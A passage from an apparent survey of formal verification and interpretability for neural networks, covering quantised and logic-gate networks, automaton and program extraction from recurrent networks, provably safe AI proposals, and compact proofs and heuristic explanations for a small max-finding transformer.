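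With 30 "for every" variables, each number needs 2³⁰ bits, or about a billion. The problem still counts as small because writing down the number of bits takes only ten decimal digits. The proof therefore assumes that the number format is part of the problem and can be enormous, and that the specification can apply logic to the individual bits of a number. The result for ReLU networks relies on neither assumption. Henzinger and colleagues point out that their specifications are more expressive than those people usually want to check.

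People have nevertheless read the theorem as showing that quantisation itself makes verification harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, call this a misunderstanding and separate the cases:

| What the verifier is given | Linear specification | Bit-level specification |
|---|---|---|
| A network already quantised to a fixed format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
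| A full-precision network plus any fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The extra hardness appears only when both assumptions hold. An ordinary 8-bit network belongs in the first row, where the worst case is in the same complexity class as for real-valued ReLU networks.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their verification tool on a 6-bit digit classifier with about 53,000 parameters. When each pixel could change by up to 4 levels, the tool settled 54 of 97 cases, while the best earlier method settled one. Although the network is fully discrete, much of the improvement came from interval arithmetic, a method used in real-valued verification. It shows that some units can never reach certain parts of their staircase. Across all their MNIST tests, the tool settled 318 cases with interval arithmetic and 107 without it.

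### Learning a circuit of logic gates

Logic-gate networks have no weights at all once trained. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to train them. Each neuron takes two bits and applies one of the 16 possible two-input logic gates, such as AND, OR or XOR. In the original design, the wiring between neurons is random and fixed, so training only chooses the gates. Some later versions, described in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), learn the wiring too.

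Training works by small adjustments, which are impossible if a neuron can only switch abruptly from one gate to another. So during training the bits become numbers between 0 and 1, and the gates become smooth formulas. AND becomes ab and OR becomes a + b − ab. Each neuron computes a mixture of all 16 gates, with shares p₁ to p₁₆ that come from a softmax:

output = p₁f₁(a, b) + p₂f₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b)

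After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest share. Suppose a neuron's mixture is 70% AND and 30% OR. For the inputs 1 and 0, the mixture outputs 0.3, while the final AND gate outputs 0. If later neurons learned to depend on that 0.3, the finished circuit may make mistakes that the trained mixture did not. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the choice of gate during training, which reduced this discretisation gap by 98%.

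The gap between the mixture and the finished circuit affects accuracy, but a proof about the circuit is still valid as long as people use the circuit rather than the mixture. The network is then itself the program, so there is no need to prove that the two agree.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, tested how easy such circuits are to verify. They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on tables of personal data to predict, for example, income or credit risk. One property they checked was global fairness, which covers every possible pair of people. If two people differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and the network is sufficiently confident about one of them, it must give both the same label. The formula contains two copies of the network, and the researchers searched for the lowest confidence at which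 the property holds.

The solver finished within eight hours for every model except the larger ones trained on German credit data, which has the most input features. Individual queries on one of the largest models, which predicts reoffending, took under ten seconds. Enlarging the output layer slowed the solver far more than adding gates to earlier layers. The network picks a label by counting how many of each label's output gates are on, so counting again caused much of the difficulty.

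On these tasks, the discrete networks were about as accurate as the conventional networks in earlier verification work. Some of the guarantees were vacuous, however. On one income dataset, under the loosest definitions of "similar" in a related robustness property, no input could reach the confidence required for the guarantee to apply.

Images are a harder test. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports that networks with 8,000 gates, almost nine times as many as the largest of these verified circuits, reach only 44% to 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the wiring. Kresse and colleagues left complex images to future work.

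Logic circuits have looked more promising for control. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained circuits to control simulated robots, including a humanoid, and the circuits performed about as well as standard networks. Each circuit divides the possible situations into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each. A verifier can therefore follow a whole cell forward in time without bounding what the controller might do within it.

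Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use this to repair controllers that fail verification. If a car could collide, the mistake may have come many steps earlier, when it was already going too fast to brake in time. Their method searches backwards for a point where a different action would have kept the car safe, then changes the circuit's output only in the relevant cells. It repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks. The resulting proof applies to the altered controller rather than the original. Unlike the ACAS Xu proofs, it covers how the vehicle moves as well as what the controller outputs.

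### Discrete values without a short algorithm

A circuit of 900 gates describes exactly what a network does, but it may not help anyone understand the network. With random wiring, there is little reason to expect the gates to form steps a programmer would recognise. Kresse and Lampert can identify which inputs influence their controllers' decisions, but that is much less than knowing the algorithm.

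*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) builds ReLU networks from parts that each compute a known logic gate, and proves that each network agrees with the corresponding logic circuit on every Boolean input. The paper notes that this doesn't show that the circuit, though readable, has learned the right rule for inputs absent from training.

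Binary addition shows how a short algorithm can help with verification. The usual circuit repeats one small block for each digit. The block takes two digits and a carry, and it outputs a digit of the sum and a new carry, which is 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1. Checking the block's eight possible inputs shows that if the incoming carry is right, so are the digit and the outgoing carry. By induction, the whole circuit adds correctly for numbers of any length.

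Now suppose training produced a different circuit that also adds 64-digit binary numbers correctly but has no repeated block. It would be just as discrete and accurate, but the eight-case argument wouldn't apply, so a verifier would need a general search over 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

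## Recurrent networks turned into automata and code

Binary addition is easy to verify at any length because one small block handles every digit. A recurrent neural network has this kind of repetition built in. It reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it updates with the same weights at every step:

new state = f(old state, next symbol)

Another function turns the hidden state into an answer, such as "accept" or "reject". If a property holds for the initial hidden state and every step preserves it, then by induction it holds for inputs of every length.

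A finite automaton works the same way, except that it has a finite set of states and a table giving the next state for each state and symbol. To check whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s, an automaton needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing.

### Clusters of hidden states

Suppose a recurrent network has learned this parity task and its hidden state is a single number. The hidden state might be 0.01 or 0.05 after strings with an even number of 1s, and 0.96 or 0.98 after strings with an odd number. These values form two clusters, and reading a 1 moves the hidden state from one cluster to the other. Replacing each cluster with a single state gives the two-state automaton.

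*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the general idea behind extracting an automaton from a recurrent network. The method starts with a separate state for every possible input sequence, then merges any two whose sequences lead the network to the same hidden state, since the network will process any later inputs the same way. In practice the hidden states are usually close rather than identical, so researchers have to choose how close they must be for the states to be merged.

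People have extracted automata from recurrent networks by clustering their hidden states since the early 1990s. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 theorem by Casey that gives some reason to expect such clusters. Under the theorem, a network that robustly learns a regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its hidden states to match the automaton. But a good test score doesn't establish that the network has learned the language robustly.

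Every recurrent network on a real computer is technically a finite automaton, because the computer stores each number in finitely many bits. Papazov and colleagues point out that this automaton is far too large to inspect. With 50 hidden numbers of 32 bits each, it could have more than 10⁴⁸¹ states. Extraction is useful only if a much smaller automaton behaves the same way.

### Learning an automaton by querying the network

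Clustering methods typically fix a partition of the hidden states before extraction begins, and a poor partition can ruin the result. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted the partition during extraction. They used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by sending a teacher two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query proposes an automaton and asks for a counterexample if it is wrong.

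Running the network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are much harder, because confirming that an automaton is right requires proving that it agrees with the network on every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore approximated the answer by building a second automaton, called an abstraction, from the network's hidden states. They divided the space of hidden states into cells, treated each cell as one state of the automaton, and followed the network from a sample point in each cell to find the transitions.

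The method then explores the two automata in parallel. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong about the network, and running the network on a suitable string settles which:

- If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and proposes a new automaton.
- If the abstraction is wrong, some cell contains hidden states that behave differently, and the method splits that cell.

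For the parity network, suppose L* has proposed the correct two-state automaton but the abstraction still has only one cell. The empty string and the string "1" fall in that cell, but the automaton assigns them to different states. The network and the automaton both accept the empty string and reject "1", so the cell has to be split. If L* had proposed a one-state automaton that accepts everything, "1" would have been a counterexample.

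The process ends when the two automata match or time runs out. For each of seven standard small languages, it found the correct automaton in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and for 36 of these networks the method converged on exactly the training language.

### Errors that perfect test scores missed

One of their networks learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Each took less than four seconds to find, while random sampling, given 400 seconds, found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied at the start.

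Another network was trained to accept only strings with balanced parentheses. It classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the method found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent". Anyone can prove that the original network is wrong by running it once on such a string.

The choice of test strings probably helped hide the errors. Valid addresses are rare among random strings, so the researchers generated them with a special function and made most of the invalid examples by altering valid ones. Accuracy on a test set drawn the same way is weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of strings.

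The email network also never yielded a useful automaton. After about three minutes, L* proposed one with 134 states, and its accuracy on the training set was close to chance. The network fit the data, but Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what it learned, even though the intended language has a short description.

### Why two matching automata don't prove agreement

Convergence shows only that two guesses about the network match each other. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) repeats the point. The abstraction takes each transition from a single sample point, but other points in the same cell might move somewhere else. In one experiment, the process converged on a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

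A full agreement proof would have to cover whole regions of hidden states instead of sample points. One could draw a region around each cluster and prove three things:

1. The network's initial state lies in the region for the automaton's initial state.
2. The network gives the automaton's answer everywhere in each region.
3. Each symbol takes every point in a region to a point in the region that the automaton's table prescribes.

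Induction would then extend the result to strings of every length. For the parity network, the last condition takes four checks, one for each pair of region and symbol. Each check covers one step of the network, so it resembles the bounded problems that ordinary verifiers already handle.

Whether the checks succeed depends on how each step changes small errors. Suppose the regions extend 0.1 on either side of 0 and 1. If each step halves the distance from the ideal value and then adds an error of at most 0.04, a distance of 0.1 becomes at most 0.09, so the state never leaves the regions. If each step increases the distance by a fifth, 0.1 becomes 0.12 and the check fails, even though the network might still classify every short string correctly.

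Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent network with ReLU units is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. The networks they studied assign a weight to each string, as language models do. Their proof relies on networks that store an unlimited string of bits in the digits of one hidden number, which requires unlimited precision. A network whose hidden states stay in a few tight clusters does nearly the opposite, so the result gives little reason to expect the region method to fail on it.

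Much extraction work still relies on samples. For example, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts small controllers from recurrent networks by fitting them to the networks' decisions on sampled runs, so that existing tools can verify the controllers.

### From a recurrent network to Python

An automaton with many states may be as hard to read as the network it came from. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover short programs instead. Their method, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on examples of a task, then automatically converts the network into Python. In one task, the network had to add two ten-digit binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from right to left.

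1. MIPS searches for a very small network that gets every example right in a test batch of 65,536. For addition, a hidden state of two numbers is enough.
2. It simplifies the weights. Rotating or stretching the space of hidden states changes none of the network's answers if the weights change to compensate, so MIPS looks for coordinates in which the weights are simple. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number, which can alter the network slightly.
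3. It records the hidden states that the network reaches on the training examples. For addition, about 10,000 points form four tight clusters, which MIPS interprets as two bits. It tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the labelling that leads to the shortest program.
4. It reads off the state machine as a lookup table. Four states and four possible pairs of input digits give 16 entries.
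5. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table, and puts them into a Python loop.

If c and d are the two input digits and b is the carry, the program for addition computes:

output digit = b XOR c XOR d
new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program first adds the rightmost digits, 1 and 1, and gets 0 with a carry of 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, plus the carry again give 0 with a carry of 1. The last step outputs the carry, so the result is 100, or 4. MIPS recovered this procedure, which is the repeated block of the usual addition circuit, from the network without any human-written code to copy.

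For tasks that involve larger whole numbers, the hidden states often form a stretched and tilted grid. MIPS recovers the grid with what Michaud and colleagues call an integer autoencoder. For example, suppose the hidden states are one-dimensional, with values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each state equals 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The program can then work with k instead of the original values.

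The simplification in step 2 can make the program much more readable. Without it, a program for adding up the last five numbers was a tangle of variables and constants such as 198 and 483, whereas the simplified program stored the five numbers and added them.

### What MIPS solved and what it proved

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks by producing a Python program that was 100% accurate. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from a few examples of each task, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence of how MIPS would compare with current models. Michaud and colleagues excluded any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS's failures came from extraction rather than training.

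MIPS nearly succeeded on some of the tasks it failed. Noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, and no short formula fitted the result, even where a person could have guessed the right one. Other networks, such as those trained to find the most frequent number in a list, appeared to store information in continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent. MIPS solved binary addition but failed at addition in every base from 3 to 7, although the networks had learned all of them.

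Michaud and colleagues verified the binary adder by translating it into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and annotating it by hand. Dafny proved that the program matches ordinary ten-bit addition on every input. Their paper and a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, describe the proof as covering any numbers, but the Dafny code fixes the length at ten bits. Extending the proof to other lengths should be easy by induction on the number of bits.

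The proof is about the Python program, and the evidence that the network agrees with the program comes from tests. For ten-digit binary numbers, one could verify the agreement by running the network on all of the million or so possible pairs. At 64 digits there are too many pairs to run, so a proof would need something like the region method.

### Running the program instead of the network

The agreement proof is unnecessary if the extracted program replaces the network. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes this for powerful AI in general. AI would discover algorithms, people would decide what requirements the code must meet, and AI would write the code along with a proof that it meets them. Computers would run only code that comes with such a proof.

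Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be far too messy to verify directly, but they don't think anyone needs to run the models themselves. In their view, neural networks are powerful because training can improve them by small adjustments, which is much easier than searching through all possible programs. Once training has found a good algorithm, conventional software should be able to run it just as efficiently. No one would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. They mention a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python.

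Under this proposal, people use only the program, so a difference between it and the network can't invalidate the proof. Such a difference might make the program perform worse than the network, or better where the network was wrong. In the journal version of their paper, Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues present MIPS as a small step in this direction. They want to counter the view that networks are too messy to verify and too laborious to turn into code.

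### Missing specifications

The most common objection is that nobody can write the specification. A specification of good behaviour for an AI that acts in the physical world has to refer to the consequences of its actions. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argues that validating such a specification would require a complete physical model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a proof about the real world would need unrealistically accurate data about its starting conditions.

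Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that guarantees about biology would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because much of how the human body works is still unknown.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many useful specifications are much easier to write. For instance, one can state precisely that nobody should gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and software that provably met this condition would make AI harder to steal or misuse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) instead proposes proving safety relative to an explicit model of the world. The model can be probabilistic, and the guarantee can be a bound on risk rather than perfect safety.

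The reply about narrow specifications seems right, but most of the objection still holds, because secure software doesn't ensure that a general-purpose AI behaves well. Making the model explicit at least lets people criticise it, but a proof that relies on a wrong model may have no bearing on what actually happens.

### Skills that may have no short program

Even with a specification, there may be no manageable program to extract. A network's weights written out as code are already a program, but one that is no easier to verify than the network. MIPS depends on finding a much shorter program. It found no suitable one for the majority tasks, and the largest hidden state among its networks had only 81 numbers. Recognising a face or translating a sentence may depend on a vast number of small regularities that don't compress into a few rules.

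Tegmark and Omohundro answer that programs don't have to be short. People already divide large programs into small functions that they can check separately, and research on language models has found recurring circuits that might serve as such parts. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to do most of the extraction. This is possible, but their claim that code could replace a network without losing performance remains speculative for anything like a language model. If it is wrong, developers would have a strong incentive to keep using the network. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that verified software would be an uncompetitive substitute for generally capable AI.

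People already know algorithms for the tasks that MIPS solved, so a programmer could have written the code directly. Extraction would be more valuable for a task with a clear specification but no known good algorithm.

### What AI theorem provers make easier

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would soon write proofs about programs. The best result they could cite was a system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. By November 2026, AI could write complete correctness proofs for small extracted programs. Papazov and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write all eight proofs about their controllers, then checked its arguments themselves.

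One of these proofs compares a 22-state controller for binary addition with the 11-state controller that generated its training examples, which is easier to prove correct. The proof divides the addition into 27 phases, such as propagating a carry, and matches the two controllers' states in each phase. Fifty small checks, which a computer can run, show that matched states write the same symbol, make the same move and lead to matched states again. Induction then extends the result to numbers of any length. The same approach took 1,509 checks for a 182-state controller that multiplies decimal numbers. It also worked for controllers that can simulate any Turing machine, a simple general model of a computer, on binary inputs, even though their training examples came from only five machines.

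Agreement with the neural networks still depends on assumptions, for example that errors in the hidden state stay below a fixed limit. For some of the networks, Papazov and colleagues used extra training to make the transitions almost exactly discrete. In the resulting binary adder, each transition puts all but about 0.00000012 of its weight on a single next state. But adding two 5,000-digit numbers consisting only of 1s takes about 50 million steps, and a bound that adds up the errors would exceed the limit after a few million. A proof for numbers of any length therefore has to show that the errors don't accumulate.

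So far, AI provers have mainly made it easier to prove properties of programs. They may also help prove that an extracted program agrees with its network, for example by finding suitable regions of hidden states, but only if the network's weights keep its errors small.

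## Finding the largest of four numbers

Agreement proofs are hard for recurrent networks because errors can build up from one step to the next. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied avoid this problem because they apply attention only once. The resulting theorems are about the trained weights themselves.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no ReLU layers and no layer normalisation. It represents each number internally as 32 values and has 8,320 weights. Each was trained on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the transformers give the correct answer for 99.92% of all lists.

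The average network therefore gets about 13,000 lists wrong, so nobody can prove it always finds the largest number. The theorems instead guarantee a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million lists, counting each list equally.

### Larger numbers get more attention

With no ReLU layers in the way, one can multiply the weight matrices together and rewrite the network exactly as a few tables. Leaving out some small terms for position, the logit of a candidate answer w is

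logit(w) = a₁C(t₁, w) + a₂C(t₂, w) + a₃C(t₃, w) + a₄C(t₄, w) + D(t₄, w)

Here t₁ to t₄ are the numbers in the list and a₁ to a₄ are their shares of attention. The copying table C gives the amount by which attending to a number changes each logit. The last number also affects the logits directly, because the network produces its answer at the last position, and table D gives this effect. One more table holds the attention scores.

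Gross and colleagues could read an algorithm off the tables, which have 64 rows and 64 columns. The attention score goes up by about 1.24 each time the number attended to increases by 1, and it hardly depends on the last number in the list. Attending to a number raises that number's logit about 21.7 above the others, on average. So the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to.

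The other terms are small. The entries of D average about 2.5 in size, and removing the effect of position on attention left the average accuracy at 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

This is a step-by-step algorithm, but the attention is often far from discrete. Raising a number's score by 1.236 multiplies its attention by e^1.236, or about 3.44. In the list (10, 9, 9, 9), the 10 gets 3.44 / (3.44 + 3) of the attention, or only 53%. The table uses the average figures above and ignores the small terms.

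| List | Attention on the 10 | Lead of 10's logit over the runner-up's |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 5, 5) | 99% | 21.4 |
| (10, 9, 8, 7) | 71% | 11.0 |
| (10, 9, 9, 9) | 53% | 1.5 |

The answer is still right in all three cases because the copying step is strong. Even a 53% to 47% split of attention gives the correct answer a lead of 1.5. The ignored terms could overturn so small a lead in a particular network, but only 252 of the 16.8 million lists have this form, with three copies of the number just below the largest. In a random list, the largest number exceeds the next by about 13 on average and gets nearly all the attention.

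The last row also depends on 3.44 being greater than 3. If a network with the same ratio took five numbers, the 9s in (10, 9, 9, 9, 9) would together get 54% of the attention, and the network would output 9.

A proof that replaced soft attention with hard attention would have to allow for a leak of 47% on such lists. Gross and colleagues' proofs instead use the soft shares throughout and check that the right answer scores highest.

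### One theorem for every set of weights

Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number b. The second is a theorem that, for any network with this architecture, b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The researchers prove this theorem by ordinary mathematics. Running the computation on a trained network then gives a proven lower bound on that network's accuracy.

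The theorem doesn't assume that the network attends to larger numbers or copies them. If that interpretation were wrong for some network, the computed bound would be low but still valid, so the same theorem applies to all 151 networks.

To stay compact, a proof has to skip some details of the network, and it must hold even if each skipped part takes the value that would do the most damage. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts it leaves out with zeros or averages and checking that the behaviour survives. Removing the effect of position on attention was such a test. It is good evidence that position matters little, but it measures an altered network, while the proof has to cover the original.

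A gap remains because the theorems are about exact real numbers, while the computer ran both the networks and the bounds in floating-point arithmetic. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods could bound the difference, but left this to future work.

### From all lists to lists with three distinct numbers

The brute-force proof runs the network on every list, which takes about 2^47 operations, or 141 trillion.

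The cubic proof takes much less computation. It checks the network only on "pure" lists, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Any list can be turned into pure lists by keeping its largest and last numbers and making the others equal. If the network is right on all the pure lists made this way, it must also be right on the original.

Take the list (10, 9, 7, 3). Its pure relatives are (10, 9, 9, 3) and (10, 7, 7, 3). The wrong answer 9 is the closest competitor, so consider the lead of 10's logit over 9's. Give the number 10 an attention weight of 1. The 9 then has a weight of 1/3.44, or 0.29, the 7 has 0.025, and the 3 has almost none. Attending to 10 adds 21.7 to the lead, attending to 9 subtracts 21.7, and attending to 7 or 3 has no effect. Dividing by the total weight gives

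- (10, 9, 9, 3): 9.1 / 1.58 = 5.7
- (10, 9, 7, 3): 15.4 / 1.32 = 11.7
- (10, 7, 7, 3): 21.7 / 1.05 = 20.7

The numerator of the middle fraction is the average of the other two numerators, and its denominator is the average of the other two denominators, so its value must lie between theirs. If the lead is positive for both pure lists, it is therefore positive for the mixed one too. The same argument works for every wrong answer and for longer lists, where one can repeat it until all the other numbers are equal. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity.

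A cruder version of the argument guarantees only 0% accuracy. Attention outputs a weighted average, which is at its worst when all the weight is on the worst item. A proof that allowed for this would have to cover the case where the network gives no attention to the largest number. The convexity argument works because it keeps the link between the numbers in the list and the attention they receive.

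There are only 87,360 ways to choose the largest, last and third numbers. The proof also considers how many copies of the third number there are, but it assumes the worst about position instead of checking every order of the list. This weakens the guarantee only slightly because position has so little effect. In total, the proof takes about 2^25 operations, 4 million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

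The missing 4.6 percentage points come from lists that the network gets right but the proof can't certify. The proof may fail to certify a list with a single 9 because the list's pure relative has two 9s, or because the numbers would be harder in a different order.

The computation saved grows quickly with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer lists or a larger range of numbers. For lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers from 0 to 63, the cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Brute force on lists of 20 would take about 2^148 operations, 2^70 times the computation used to train the large language model GPT-3. Each theorem still covers only one list length.

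The proofs also show which groups of lists the network certainly gets right, so one can use them to derive a bound for inputs that aren't uniformly random. The bound may be poor if those inputs are concentrated in groups the proofs couldn't certify.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker guarantees

The cubic proof is named for the amount of computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. That is manageable for 64 tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000, typical of early language models, has about 10^14 combinations of three tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that consider only two tokens at a time, which required them to use more of the algorithm.

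Suppose the largest number is 40 and the third number is at least 5 smaller, so it is between 0 and 35. The cubic proof checks each of these 36 possibilities. A sub-cubic proof checks a single hypothetical number that receives as much attention as any of them and harms the output as much when copied. These two properties may come from different numbers, such as 35 for attention and 2 for harm. If the right answer still scores highest with this hypothetical number, it scores highest in all 36 cases.

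This works because attention rises with the size of the number, so numbers well below 40 get little of it. The proof counts a list as an error if it contains a number too close to the largest but not equal to it. The required gap varies by case, but if it were always 5, this rule alone would count 23% of all lists as errors.

Bounding terms separately can also make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one term is 10 when the largest number is odd and −10 when it is even, while another is −10 when it is odd and 10 when it is even, plus a small amount that depends on the last number. Their sum is always close to 0. But adding the lowest value of each gives about −20, which would require the largest number to be both even and odd. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average part of one term into the other before taking the minimum. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

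They could also save work on the attention table. In a rank-one table, each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, as in a multiplication table, so 128 numbers describe all 4,096 entries. Any table is a sum of rank-one tables. In the sum for the attention table, the largest has a size of about 7,800 and the next only about 13. The largest table's row numbers, which depend on the last number in the list, are almost constant, and its column numbers rise with the number attended to. This pattern is the first half of the recovered algorithm, in a form that a proof can use.

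The table below gives averages over the 151 networks. The proofs marked "quadratic" bound the approximation error without multiplying the weight matrices together.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% (exact) | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, approximate attention | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
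| Sub-cubic, approximate attention and direct effect | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^13 |
| Quadratic attention | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |
| Quadratic attention and direct effect | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^13 |

The last column counts the values that a proof must look up because it doesn't explain them. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 logits for each of 16.8 million lists, or about a billion values. The cubic proof needs only the three large tables and two small ones for position, which have 12,800 entries in total.

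The proofs near the bottom of the table don't reduce computation at this size. They would do so only with larger vocabularies and wider networks, and the reduction would be limited because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the copying table and had to multiply it out in every proof.

A 28% guarantee is weak but not vacuous, since always answering 63 would be right only 6% of the time. Some other variants give vacuous guarantees. One that approximated the direct effect without a special technique for bounding the leftovers guaranteed correct answers on about 57 of the 16.8 million lists.

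### Using proofs to grade explanations

Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, those that used more understanding tended to give worse bounds. These proofs were also shorter and left out more of the network, so the worse bounds don't necessarily mean that understanding is unhelpful. When the researchers held the strategy fixed and compared networks, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention table was closer to rank one. A more accurate explanation therefore gave a better bound for the same amount of work.

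Gross and colleagues suggest using this to measure how good an explanation is. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the criteria. Jaburi had contributed one of the proofs in Gross and colleagues' paper, so this judgment isn't entirely independent.

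The approach penalises explanations that merely sound right, because any error or omission lowers the bound. So far, though, researchers have used it to grade explanations they already had. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

### Small errors that a proof can't ignore

The attention table is the product of four weight matrices. A rank-one table approximates it with very little error. Approximating each of the four matrices separately would save more work, because the full product would never have to be computed. But when Gross and colleagues did this and assumed that the separate errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial.

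For example, suppose each leftover is a 100-by-100 matrix whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1, with random signs. Each entry in the product of two such matrices is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.01. If all the terms had the same sign, the sum would have size 1. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the typical size of the sum is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1.

Each additional matrix multiplies the worst-case error by 10 but leaves the typical error at 0.1. With four matrices, the worst-case error is 100. If the useful part of the product has size 10, the actual error is about 1% of it, but a proof that uses only the sizes of the entries has to allow for an error ten times as large as the useful part.

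In this small network, multiplying the matrices shows that the errors cancel. This is much harder in a deep network, where ReLUs or softmaxes come between the matrices and the result depends on the input. A proof could skip the multiplication if there were a short reason for the cancellation, but the errors may cancel only because nothing made their signs line up. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and suspect that in many networks no short explanation of the cancellation exists.

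This problem is more serious than loose bounds on a toy task, because understanding the algorithm better doesn't remove it. Someone who knows exactly what a network does may still be unable to prove, with little compute, that the rest of the network doesn't interfere. These transformers also have no clean-up step that could remove errors along the way.

### Best guesses instead of worst cases

ARC concluded from this work that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. We often can't prove that something has no hidden structure, even when it very probably has none. ARC compares the structureless errors to the digits of π. Mathematicians expect a tenth of those digits to be 0, because they know of no reason for any digit to be favoured, but nobody has proved it.

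ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation is a way to make a best guess by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. In the example with random signs, this would give an estimated error of 0.1 rather than 100. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, applied the idea to the same networks that find the largest of four numbers. He roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the errors rather than bounding them, and his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

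A heuristic explanation, however, guarantees nothing. The estimate can be too high, and discovering more structure can overturn it. If someone had deliberately arranged for the leftover signs to line up, the error would be 100. A proof would have allowed for that, while the heuristic estimate would stay at 0.1 until someone noticed the arrangement. ARC hopes to make such conclusions reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, but defining how thorough the search must be is much harder than defining a valid proof.

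### Counting surprise in bits

Compact proofs have two measures of quality, length and tightness, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. ARC's alternative, surprise accounting, uses a single measure, which adds how surprising the explanation is to how surprising the behaviour remains given that explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, and an event with a probability of one half carries one bit.

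ARC illustrates this with the earlier circuit of logic gates that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of its 256 outputs is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so the total is 256 bits.

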